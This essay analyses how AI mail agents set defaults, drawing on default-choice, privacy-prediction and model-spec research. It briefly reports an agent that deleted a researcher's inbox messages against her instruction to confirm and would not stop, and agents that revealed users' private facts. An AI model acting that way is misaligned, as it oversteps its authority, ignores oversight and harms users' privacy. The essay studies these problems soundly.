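Until November 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the savings plan. It then switched to a telephone system, under which employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. The share who joined soon after being hired was 28 percentage points higher when employees had to choose. Under the telephone system, savings rates took up to 30 months to reach the level that employees had chosen almost immediately when they had to return the form. Other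 features of the plan changed at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive, so requiring a choice may have had an even larger effect.

They then built a model to work out which approach suits which workforce. In their model, each employee has an ideal savings rate that the company doesn't know. The further the default is from that ideal, the more the employee loses, and the loss continues until they make the effort to change it. If employees want similar things and rarely procrastinate, the company should set a default in the middle. If they want very different things and often procrastinate, it should make them choose. If they differ widely but procrastinate less, it should set a default near one end of the range, so that those who want something very different have a strong reason to change it soon.

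Procrastination matters for agents because an agent with a bad default repeats the mistake with every invitation until the user changes the setting. Suppose a user needs five minutes to make a careful choice at sign-up and receives 100 invitations like the Thursday one each year. If nobody would otherwise change the default, the benefits of requiring a choice outweigh the time it takes within a year whenever *q* is between 2.5% and about 99.9%. The benefits would be much smaller if users who disliked the default would change it within a day or two.

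Reminders may not be enough to get them to change it. Carroll and colleagues studied a survey about retirement saving sent to 1,503 employees of another company who hadn't joined its plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. A line in a welcome email about where to find the settings probably wouldn't help the lawyer much.

But requiring a choice works only if people know what they want. Carroll and colleagues favour defaults when they don't, such as when employees have to divide their savings between investment funds. Someone who has never used a mail agent is in a similar position, so their answer at sign-up may be a guess. It might be better to require the choice after the user has seen twenty or so of the agent's draft replies.

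The model also applies to companies that set separate defaults for different groups. An employer who can only roughly estimate each person's ideal still has to consider how much people differ within each group. If the lawyers who use an agent disagree widely, there is still a case for making each of them choose, even if lawyers have a separate default.

### Whether unwanted actions really cost more

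Much of the case for caution depends on assuming that an unwanted action is 30 times as bad as failing to take a wanted one. If the two were equally bad, an agent that can't ask should act whenever *p* is above 50%, and the majority default would be the best single default.

One reason to think *L* is larger is that actions are often harder to reverse. If the lawyer finds an unanswered invitation at noon, she can still accept it, but she can't take back an acceptance the agent has already sent. However, she can accept late only while the invitation is still open. The recruiter can't recover a slot that the colleague has given to somebody else, and an agent that hesitates may permanently miss a cheap fare or a filing deadline. Designers should therefore compare what the user can still do after each error.

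Other people's reliance is a better reason. Once the colleague has a yes, he may turn down another meeting, book a room and start preparing. Withdrawing then inconveniences him as well, and the lawyer may lose some of his goodwill. An unanswered message can also inconvenience him, but he is less likely to make plans based on it. Reliance grows with time, so *L* depends partly on how soon the user notices what the agent did.

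*L* should include the trouble caused to the colleague, even though the lawyer doesn't bear all of it. A client's right to confidentiality shouldn't be counted in *L*, because the lawyer's professional duty rules out breaching it, however much time that would save.

People also tend to blame others more for harmful acts than for harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, reports an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If both kinds of judgement follow bell curves, a randomly chosen judgement of a harmful act would be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The difference was larger for morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, which could inflate the estimate.

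This leniency towards omissions might help an agent less than it helps a bystander. A preliminary version of the analysis in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, suggests that the effect may be weaker when someone is highly responsible for the person affected. A secretary whose job is to answer the mail can't easily excuse leaving it unanswered as a mere omission, and users may judge a mail agent the same way.

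It isn't obvious that a designer should count harsher blame as an additional harm. The lawyer loses the same afternoon whether the agent acts wrongly or wrongly holds back. But if she is angry enough to withdraw the agent's access to her mail, she also loses the time its later welcome actions would have saved, which comes to an hour for thirty actions at two minutes each. The designer can count the effects of what users do when they are angry without treating their anger as an accurate measure of the harm.

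Users seldom notice when an agent fails to do something they would have wanted, so complaints will tend to overrepresent unwanted actions relative to missed ones. A company that adjusts its agent in response to complaints may make it increasingly cautious without noticing what its users are losing.

LookOut partly solved this problem. In manual mode, users could have its icon display a red check mark whenever the program would have acted, and a summary appeared when they moved the cursor over it. A mail agent could similarly show the recruiter a weekly list of the invitations it left alone. Reviewing the list would take him a few minutes, and his reactions would help the designer estimate how many actions the agent misses and how much they matter.

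Some evidence also suggests that people can mind missed actions more than false alarms. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) studied an assistant that detected meeting requests in email. They compared two versions that were both 50% accurate, one that avoided false alarms and one that avoided missed requests. People were more accepting of the version that avoided missed requests, probably because they could easily ignore a wrongly detected request but had to do the scheduling themselves when the assistant missed one. The result might well be the opposite for an assistant that sent the replies.

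### Drafts, delays and undo

An agent can ask by drafting a reply and leaving the user to send or delete it. Suppose the recruiter takes half a minute to check and send a draft, which saves him a minute and a half, and the lawyer takes a quarter of a minute to look at one and delete it. Drafting is then better than leaving the message alone when *p* is above about 14%, and the agent should send the reply itself only when *p* is above 99.2%. This calculation assumes that both users open their drafts in time and read them, since a user who sends every draft unread has the same problem as one who approves every prompt.

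Horvitz recommends doing less under uncertainty, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. An agent could mark Thursday at three as tentative in the lawyer's calendar without telling the colleague. If she doesn't want the meeting, she deletes the entry. The recruiter gains less than he would from an acceptance, since the colleague is still waiting, but the slot is reserved.

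Delayed sending, such as the countdown that Yan proposes, is closer to acting than a draft is, because the message goes out if the user doesn't respond. This makes drafts safer for the lawyer and delays more convenient for the recruiter.

How much a delay helps depends on how many unwanted messages users cancel in time. If they cancel half, the expected loss falls from 60 minutes to 30, and the threshold for acting rather than holding back falls from 96.8% to 93.8%. If they cancel nine in ten, the threshold falls to 75%. If the lawyer is in court with her phone off, the delay doesn't help her because she can't cancel anything. A countdown that runs only while the user is active would help, but the colleague might then wait all day for his answer.

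Undo reduces *L* only to the extent that the user can restore the earlier situation. The agent can remove the meeting from the lawyer's calendar, but once the colleague has read her acceptance, only a second message can withdraw it, and that may look worse than a refusal would have. Undo doesn't help if the agent has read a user's private messages or sent a client's name outside the firm. It also works only if the user notices the action in time.

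Delays and undo also need software that enforces them. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. If a ten-minute delay is only an instruction, the agent may skip that too. The mail program itself should hold the message and give the user a cancel button that works whatever the agent does.

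## Predicting what one particular user would object to

An agent guessing what a user wants might know her age and job, some of her past decisions, or those of similar people. Wu and colleagues tested how well a program can use such evidence to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. Sharing data is different from answering a colleague, but an agent can do either task correctly and still annoy its user.

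### Training an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and kept the answers of 203. Participants imagined living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called Mira. They first answered questions about privacy, which the researchers hoped would make them as careful as they would be with a real assistant. Each person then saw 20 requests to Mira, such as planning a weekend of surfing or paying the rent. Every request came with a list of the data Mira asked to use and the program that would receive each item. For each item, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no, after which Mira would ask again. In five of the 20 requests, the list included data that the task didn't need.

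People agreed about harmless data and were divided about sensitive data. The published figures give the standard deviation of the answers for each kind of data. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the standard deviation gives the share of people in the minority, for whom a default based on the majority's answer would be wrong.

| Kind of data | Standard deviation | Implied minority |
|---|---|---|
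| Account credentials | 0.498 | 46% |
| Driver's licence number | 0.489 | 40% |
| Social security number | 0.475 | 34% |
| Travel destination | 0.259 | 7% |
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 3% |
| Music listening history | 0.125 | 2% |

A common default is fine for someone's taste in music, but for passwords it would be wrong for nearly half of the participants. Wu and colleagues place more emphasis on how similar people are. Among pairs of participants who answered the same requests, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. This is less agreement than it sounds, because about 69% of the "always" and "never" answers used to test the predictor were "always", and two people who each said "always" that often at random would match about 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured overlap slightly differently.

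For work tasks, 91.2% of participants' answers let Mira share the data with a calendar program, at least on that occasion. The lawyer might well have agreed too, since letting software see that an afternoon is free doesn't book it.

### How the predictor works

The predictor combines two methods. In the first, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) predicts the user's next decision from their past decisions and a short description of their age, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. This is called *in-context learning* because the model picks up a pattern from examples in its instructions, so nobody has to retrain it when a new kind of data appears.

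The second method, *collaborative filtering*, works like the product recommendations in an online shop. It finds users who have made similar decisions and predicts that this user will decide as they did. It can't make predictions about a kind of data it has never seen. The combined version adds the most confident of these predictions to the language model's instructions.

To test the predictor, Wu and colleagues hid a fifth of the requests, predicted the answers from the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every answer once. Collaborative filtering alone was right 83.3% of the time, in-context learning alone 84.4%, and the combination 85.1%.

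That accuracy depends on the user's own history. The predictor was right 66.9% of the time without any past decisions, 77.7% with one to four past requests, and 85.1% with the full history of four to 16 requests. A request usually covered several items, so one to four requests probably meant about eight decisions. That is a modest amount to ask of a new user, and less work than writing rules in advance.

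In the test, 69.3% of the decisions favoured sharing, so a program that always shared would have been right more often than the predictor was for new users with no history.

The language model also gave each prediction a confidence score. Accuracy rose to 94.4% among predictions that met a strict threshold, but only 25.9% did. An agent that asked the user about the rest would still ask about roughly three in four decisions.

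### What 85% accuracy buys

Whether the predictor is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the test's 7,563 decisions, people allowed sharing in 5,244 and refused in 2,319. The predictor shared in 85.2% of the cases where people allowed it, or about 4,468, and in 15.2% of the cases where they refused, or about 352.

Suppose a welcome share is worth 1, an unwanted share costs *k*, and withholding is worth 0. The three policies then compare as follows.

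| Policy | Welcome shares | Unwanted shares | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 5,244 | 2,319 | 5,244 − 2,319*k* |
| Follow the predictor | 4,468 | 352 | 4,468 − 352*k* |
| Never share | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor does better than both never sharing and always sharing when *k* is between about 0.4 and 12.7. It does better than never sharing when 352*k* is less than 4,468, which gives the upper limit. Compared with always sharing, it misses 776 welcome shares but avoids 1,967 unwanted ones, so it does better when *k* is above 776/1,967, which gives the lower limit.

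This is a wide range. When *k* is 1, so that an unwanted share does as much harm as a welcome one does good, the predictor scores 4,116 and always sharing scores 2,925. The predictor's advantage is largest when *k* is about 2.3, where both defaults score zero and the predictor gains 70% of what perfect knowledge of every user would. But in the invented example, an unwanted acceptance takes up an hour of the lawyer's time and a welcome one saves her two minutes, so *k* is 30. A predictor with these error rates would then do more harm than good, and the agent should hold back unless it can ask.

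The range is narrower for users whom the agent hardly knows.

| Past requests available | Accuracy | Welcome shares made | Unwanted shares made | Values of *k* for which prediction beats both defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 65.7% | 30.6% | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 79.1% | 25.4% | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 85.2% | 15.2% | 0.4 to 12.7 |

So the predictor has some use even for a new user. It is right slightly less often than a program that always shares, but it makes less than a third as many unwanted shares.

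The calculation rests on two assumptions that favour prediction. One is that only "always" and "never" count as answers. When Mira asked for data that the task needed, people chose one of these just 44.5% of the time. In the other cases they wanted Mira to ask again next time, and the test left those cases out. A predictor that decided them would override the user's stated wish to be asked.

The other assumption is that all errors of one kind are equally serious. Telling a weather service where someone is going on holiday is a smaller mistake than giving a shop their social security number. The predictor's accuracy also varied with the type of data. It got 92.0% of decisions right when they involved calendar programs and 76.4% when they involved text messages. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share them in 87.5% of the cases where people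 would have allowed it.

A designer can also set a different default for each type of data. For example, an agent could always share travel destinations and never share passwords, without knowing anything about the user. Wu and colleagues don't report how well such defaults would have done on these decisions, but the defaults would be harder to beat than either row in the table.

### Well-predicted and badly predicted users

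The predictor's accuracy averaged 85.1% but varied widely between users. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of them. Its average accuracy was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth.

These differences affect whether following the predictor is better than never sharing. Among the best-predicted fifth of users, 98.0% of the predictor's shares were welcome, or about 49 welcome shares for each unwanted one. For these users, following the predictor is therefore better unless an unwanted share is more than about 49 times as bad as a welcome one is good. Among the worst-predicted fifth, only 69.2% of the shares were welcome, so the limit falls to about 2.2 times. (Both limits are approximate because they come from averages across users.) A company that looked only at the overall range might give the predictor the same freedom for everyone, which would harm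 the worst-predicted users.

Wu and colleagues looked for traits that could identify the badly predicted users in advance. Trust in AI, use of AI and concern about privacy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The badly predicted users had somewhat fewer past requests (9.4 on average, compared with 11.7), and their decisions tended to vary more between areas of life. An agent can therefore learn that a user is hard to predict, but mostly after its predictions about that user turn out wrong.

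### Profiles and descriptions

Researchers were trying to predict which permissions a user would grant long before language-model agents existed. On phones, a common method was to sort people into a few *profiles* based on their past choices and give a new user the settings of the profile that seemed to fit. This suited phones because apps ask for the same few things, such as location and contacts. Wu and colleagues point out that these methods work only for kinds of data that their designers included, and that notable systems for earlier voice assistants covered just 15. An agent that does tasks as different as planning a holiday and filing a tax return will soon need kinds of data that are not on any such list.

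Instead of using profiles, a designer might describe the user in words and have a language model answer as that person would. Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested this in *PrivacySim*, using the answers of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including 200 of the people who trained Mira. Participants in the other studies answered questions such as who should be able to see what someone tells a medical chatbot. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 9,400 questions on behalf of these people. The models received up to three kinds of information about each person: demographics, experience with AI, and stated attitudes to privacy. They were never given any of the person's actual decisions about sharing data.

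The best model gave the same answer as the person 40.4% of the time. Choosing the most popular answer to each question would have matched the person's answer more often, 48.8% of the time. On the questions about Mira, the most popular answer matched 54.0% of the time and the best model 42.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 85.1% that Wu and colleagues' predictor achieved, because it chose between yes and no, while most questions here had four or five possible answers.

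Flemings and Annavaram warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they worked out the popular answers from real responses, including those of the people in the test, while the models had no responses to learn from. But a company can survey its users, so a default based on popular answers would have much the same advantage in practice.

The descriptions helped a little. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 38.6% with a description of the person's experience and attitudes and 35.3% with no description. But when Flemings and Annavaram used a looser score that also accepted answers one step away on five-point scales, the best model scored 62.7% with the description and 62.3% without it. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference, so newer models may not solve the problem by themselves.

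Stated attitudes alone usually helped the models less than a person's experience with AI did, probably because people who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway. The models also had trouble with people who use AI a lot and express little concern. A description raised accuracy for this group by only about one percentage point. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated experience with AI as a sign of willingness to share, when these people were more careful. The recruiter could easily belong to this group, since he may use AI all day and still not want it to write to candidates.

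The 66.9% accuracy without history fits this pattern, since the predictor there also had only a description of the user. In both studies, predicting from a description was less accurate than assuming that the user was like most people. If an agent works for a lawyer whose decisions it has never seen, it probably shouldn't let her job, age and opinions about technology override a well-chosen common default.

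### Four ways a prediction fails

A predictor that lacks history on a user can gather it over time if the user stays, but inconsistent choices are a harder problem. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the home, but tended to refuse when it came to social life, money and shopping. The predictor was right about this person only 49.0% of the time, even though their choices followed a simple pattern. The researchers think that many approvals in the first three areas led the predictor to wrongly predict approval in the others, and that it made the reverse mistake when its data was mostly refusals.

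This is also how an agent can read too much into past approvals. Suppose the lawyer lets her agent accept invitations to a dentist's appointment and a school concert. Because accepting the colleague's invitation is the same kind of action, the agent may conclude that she is happy for it to do that as well. But she sees the first two as errands and the third as part of her work. The agent has to learn which of these differences matter to her, and a list of past approvals may not show which ones do.

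Users approve some requests by mistake. When Mira asked for data that a task didn't need, participants who wrongly thought it was needed shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learns from these decisions will reproduce them, and so can give away data that users would have kept if they had understood the request. The accuracy figures don't reflect these mistakes, because the test counted whatever people chose as correct.

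An agent may also know something true about a user that has nothing to do with the present request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) studies this problem. In one example, a user asks for audio to help with falling asleep, and the assistant has stored a preference for music with a strong rhythm. The preference looks relevant because the request is also about audio, so the assistant recommends something fast.

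The RPEval test pairs everyday requests with stored preferences and has a model choose whether to ignore the preference, consider it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to judge whether the preference applied. The models were much better at using a preference that mattered. GPT-4.1, for example, recognized 96% of the cases where the preference should determine the answer, but only 28% of those where it should be ignored.

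Feng and colleagues say the problem arises partly because words in a model's instructions become more likely to appear in its answer, even when they are irrelevant. When a user asked for a present for a cat, a stored preference for lively reunions pushed the suggestions towards a party. The researchers also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant facts, but their results hardly support this, since the smallest of the four models did worst. They used artificial requests and models no newer than GPT-5, so current assistants may do better.

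The researchers propose a remedy. The model predicts how the user would have phrased each thing they might have meant, then compares those phrasings with the actual request. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep audio suggests that a preference for energetic music doesn't apply. In one comparison, this method raised the share of preferences that the model handled correctly from about 40% to 52%. It also fixed around 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. The researchers had picked those cases because the assistant got them wrong, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much the method would improve everyday use.

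The agent could misjudge what the lawyer wants because it remembers how much she likes seeing her colleagues. When she writes "Make Thursday bearable", it might fill her free afternoon with plans to see them. An agent that knew less about her might have left the afternoon free.

### Acting with personal information

Personalization also changes how people feel about an agent. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 450 people in the United States. Each participant provided three facts useful for a conversation and three they wanted to keep from the others in it. An agent then spoke for them in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives.

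The experiment varied which facts the agent had and how freely it could send messages. One version had all six facts and no guidance about which were private, a privacy-aware version had only the three harmless ones, and a third had none. Participants either approved every message, approved only those that a separate program flagged as sensitive, or watched the agent send everything by itself.

The agent with all six facts revealed at least one private fact to every participant it served, and they disliked it. Among people who approved every message, those with the privacy-aware agent rated their concern about privacy 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than those with the six-fact agent, and their willingness to use the agent 1.1 points higher. But willingness was also 1.0 points higher among people whose agent had no facts about them, so in this experiment the harmless facts made people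 little more willing to use an agent. The chats were short and partly scripted, which may have given the agent few chances to use the facts it had.

Having users approve only the flagged messages removed much of the damage, and people were then almost as willing to use the agent that knew their secrets as the privacy-aware one. The flagging program applied the same general idea of sensitive information to everyone, so a common standard for when to ask largely made up for careless personalization. This approach may not work as well outside the experiment, because Zhang and colleagues replaced 14 participants for whom the flagging had gone wrong.

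Of the people whose agent revealed private facts, 37% didn't notice, although they had named those facts themselves a few minutes earlier. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to train a predictor. Of those who did notice and were able to edit the message, 89% took something out. An agent that treats an unedited message as consent would learn correctly from these people, but would wrongly conclude that those who didn't notice had agreed to the disclosure.

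### The argument for personalization

Supporters of personalization can argue as follows:

1. Users want different things from the same action, and part of this difference lasts.
2. An agent can learn enough about a user to predict what that user wants.
3. Acting on these predictions does less harm than following a common default.
4. The agent acts in this user's name, so this user's wishes should count for more than what other people would want.

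If all four are true, an agent should go by what it predicts its own user would welcome, even when most reasonable users would want something else.

The evidence for the first premise is good for sensitive matters such as passwords, where people disagree, and weak for matters such as music, where they mostly agree. Yan's participants approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier ruled out, so some of the disagreement is between one person's earlier and later judgments, which gives the agent nothing stable to learn.

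The second premise holds for a consistent user after about a dozen requests, but not for most users on their first day. Nobody has shown that it holds for actions like sending a reply, since the best figures are about permission to share data in hypothetical future scenarios.

Whether an agent should predict a particular user's objections depends on how harmful its mistakes would be and what else it could do. Prediction works better than a single default for all actions in a wide range of cases, but the agent may also be able to ask the user or rely on a sensible default for each kind of action. The case for prediction is strongest when wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are about equally bad, and the agent would otherwise have to interrupt the user many times a day.

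People who favour a common standard can accept the fourth premise and reply that an agent respects the lawyer by following what she has said and done, whereas collaborative filtering fills her calendar because people who made similar decisions were glad to have theirs filled. This is still a group default, even though the groups are small and unnamed. The reply has less force against a predictor that uses only her own decisions, such as in-context learning alone. That method was nearly as accurate as the combined one, though its rate of unwanted shares was somewhat higher, at 17.9% compared with 15.2%.

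One privacy objection is that the agent has to keep a record of the user's decisions to predict her objections. A list of everything the lawyer has refused to share would show what she wants to hide. Supporters can answer that the record can be small, since about eight decisions brought the predictor most of the gain, and that it can be kept from the part of the agent that writes to other people. In the design that Wu and colleagues envisage, the agent's main language model has no direct access to the permission assistant, which could help to keep the record from that model. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had no such separation, and it put its users' secrets in the chat.

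Another objection is that a personalized agent can be hard to predict, even for its own user. The lawyer may not know what it will do with the next invitation, because its predictions change as her history grows. It could handle the same message differently in October than it did in May. This is a bigger problem for users with inconsistent habits, whom the agent also predicts less accurately.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a user's preferences can change. Suppose the lawyer answered thirty invitations herself because she was preparing for a long trial. After the trial, she would be glad of some help and some company. But the agent has learned to leave her invitations alone, so it keeps doing that, and each invitation she answers herself looks like further evidence that it was right. A common default doesn't have this problem because it isn't based on her past behavior.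 Wu and colleagues accept that preferences change with circumstances, and they want users to be able to revoke permissions and correct the assistant. That helps if she notices the problem, but she may not think of the agent's silence as a decision. The agent would have to ask her now and then about preferences it already predicts with confidence, even though most of those questions will turn out to be unnecessary.

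## Common defaults with personal exceptions

An agent can rely too much on the lawyer's past behavior, by still leaving her invitations alone after her trial, or too much on what other users like, by accepting every invitation. Under a *mixed rule*, the agent applies a shared default until evidence about the user displaces it. The Restatement's order of interpretation is a mixed rule because the agent follows the meaning it knows the principal intended and uses a reasonable interpretation only when it doesn't know.

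Supporters of either position can accept the mixed rule because it leaves open how much evidence is needed to override a default. If one hint is enough, the rule amounts to personalization, but if only a clear instruction is enough, it is close to a common standard. The answer may also depend on the action, since a hint that the lawyer likes short replies might justify shortening a reply but not sending it.

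### Explicit and implicit overrides

OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its rules for models by what can override them. In the October 2025 edition, users could not change rules at the two highest levels, root and system. Only an explicit instruction from the user, or from the developer whose product runs on the model, could override user-level defaults. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history could also override *guidelines*, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

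Guidelines cover things like tone and style, while user-level defaults include truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI says these defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", because people rely on them. If a user has to ask for a change, they know it has happened.

In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization may not override anything above guideline level. OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so another company's mail agent could let personalization override more.

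Under this scheme, the agent can learn from the lawyer's sent mail that she writes formally and signs with her full name, and draft the Thursday reply in that style. OpenAI covers whether to send the reply separately, in its rules about actions.

### Memory and personalization in the 2026 edition

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it adds a section on using context, memory and personalization in proportion to the task. It also drops most of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI now wants style to follow each user's language, culture and habits, as judged from feedback and context. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the levels of authority and the principles containing the limit on personalization were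 essentially unchanged.

The new examples show that good evidence about a user doesn't always entitle the agent to act on it. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The model has access to an old order confirmation in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It counts both ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking as mistakes.

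The old confirmation is strong evidence that the user has an allergy but weaker evidence that they want this restaurant to know, although most people with a severe allergy presumably would. thezvi agrees with the default but finds the example odd, since pad thai usually comes with peanuts and someone with the allergy probably wouldn't order it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

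Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example, in which a user once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order it if they do. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking, because the instruction was about the user's own impulses. Similarly, if the lawyer said "Don't book my afternoons" so that she could prepare for a trial, the instruction probably shouldn't stop the agent from accepting a meeting about that trial.

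The model may also use a preference that a user mentioned earlier if the user can see the assumption and correct it. When it compares job offers, for instance, it can give weight to predictable hours and explain that it did so because the user once said they mattered. An agent has to show its assumption before it sends a message, or the correction will come too late.

A default may still apply even when there is good evidence that the user would prefer an exception. For example, a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan account. Many committed Democrats might enjoy the partisan version, so the risk of guessing wrong can't be OpenAI's only reason for withholding it.

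The new edition also discusses a user who is about to send an angry email and may regret it. The model can point this out, but it should not act as though the user had already made the choice it expects them to make later. OpenAI wrote this about choices people might reconsider, but the principle extends to unstated preferences. Even if the agent is nearly certain that the recruiter would agree to Thursday, it should not act as though he already has.

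### Scope of autonomy and side effects

In September 2025, OpenAI added two sections about agents to its rules. One requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals it may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes flights, a hotel near the meetings, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks for corrections. After that it may book without further questions, but it may not exceed the agreed limits, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

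The scope must not be so narrow that the agent keeps asking about trivial things, because users would get into the habit of approving everything. Every scope also expires, and the agent must then stop until the user confirms a new one. For a mail agent, expiry would partly solve the problem of a lawyer whose wishes change after her trial, since the agent would have to ask her again.

A product's design can also set the scope, as when a coding program offers an option to apply changes automatically. Michael and Roesner (2026), who surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, likewise distinguish product-level permissions from user-level ones. This matters for a mixed rule because evidence about one user can override only a default that the product leaves open. For example, the recruiter's enthusiasm makes no difference if a mail program gives its agent no way to send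 messages.

The other section is about *side effects*, which include spending money, sending email and deleting files. The agent should keep them to a minimum, prefer actions that are easy to reverse and avoid bad surprises. If it is still unsure what the user wants, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios". For the Thursday message, that again favours a draft. In the same document, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users resemble an average, reasonable person so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. The model can thus rely on the average user when it interprets a request, but should be more cautious when it acts.

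The 2025 edition gives an example similar to the Thursday case. If a user is having trouble with a colleague or friend, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never contact that person on its own initiative. A user who has put an agent in charge of their inbox has authorized more than suggestions, but hasn't clearly authorized the agent to commit their time.

In the 2026 edition, the rules on side effects moved from root level to user level. thezvi regrets this, although he reports that Opus, one of Anthropic's models, judged that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The move does make it clearer that a user's explicit instruction can override these rules but the user's history cannot. The recruiter can tell the agent to accept meetings without checking, but the agent may not infer this permission from thirty meetings that he accepted.

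However, a user's past behavior can also make the agent more cautious. If the lawyer has answered her last thirty invitations herself, the agent can leave the next one alone without overriding any rule about side effects. Under OpenAI's scheme, an agent therefore needs much more evidence to act than to hold back.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because the model should also use a person's history to interpret their instructions. "Look after my inbox" may reasonably include booking meetings when the user is a recruiter who has always had his assistants book them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the agreement on scope as "explicit or implicit", so a designer could treat a long pattern of approval as implicit agreement.

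Even a clear permission has limits. Clubic reports an example in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. The user gave the permission with ordinary invoices in mind.

All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges current models don't yet fully follow the new edition.

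### How Anthropic's constitution treats unstated wishes

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should behave, tells the model to read a request neither too literally nor too freely. The model should also consider the aim behind the request and the unstated standards a good answer must meet. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. The programmer probably also wants Claude to keep to the same programming language, even if they would never think to mention it.

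If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask, and it should not assume too much about what somebody "really" wants. Anthropic sets the outer limits on defaults, companies that build products on Claude can change the defaults within those limits, and users can change them as far as those companies allow. The constitution doesn't specify which defaults a hint can override and which require an explicit instruction, so Claude more often has to judge whether it has enough evidence to depart from a default. Relying on judgment suits unusual cases better but makes the agent harder to predict.

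The constitution also contains an exercise that resembles a reasonable-user standard, though it is mainly about harm. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers could do little damage.

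A designer could adapt the exercise to preferences by imagining everyone who might write "Look after my inbox" and choosing the policy that serves them best, but the result would still be a common default. A common default makes sense for preventing harm because a dangerous user has a reason to lie about who they are. The lawyer has no such reason, so once the agent has good evidence of what she wants, it no longer needs to consider who else might have written her message.

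### Impersonal, chosen and personalized defaults

Legal scholars were debating how to combine shared and individual defaults well before the question arose for AI agents. *Deciding by Default* (Sunstein, 2013) compares an *impersonal default*, the same for everyone, with *active choice*, in which people must decide for themselves, and a *personalized default*, based on what is known about each person. Sunstein weighs the effort of deciding against the harm from mistakes. Like Carroll and colleagues, he favours a shared default when people want similar things or find the question unfamiliar, and active choice when they differ and know what they want. Personalized defaults could match the accuracy of individual choice without the effort, if the information behind them is good.

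Sunstein also sees a disadvantage in personalized defaults even when they are accurate. People learn what they like partly by choosing, and they get less practice when their past choices determine the next one. If an agent fills the recruiter's week with the kinds of meeting he accepted last year, he may never find out that he now prefers longer conversations with fewer people. An impersonal default also reduces this practice, but it doesn't grow narrower with each choice he makes.

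Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, propose a way to personalize defaults. Researchers would study a sample of people closely and have them choose carefully among the possible terms of a contract or will. They would then look for characteristics that go with each choice, and everyone else would get the terms preferred by the people in the sample they most resemble. For example, husbands are more likely than wives to leave everything to their spouse, so when someone dies without a will, the law could divide the property differently depending on whether the person was a man or a woman.

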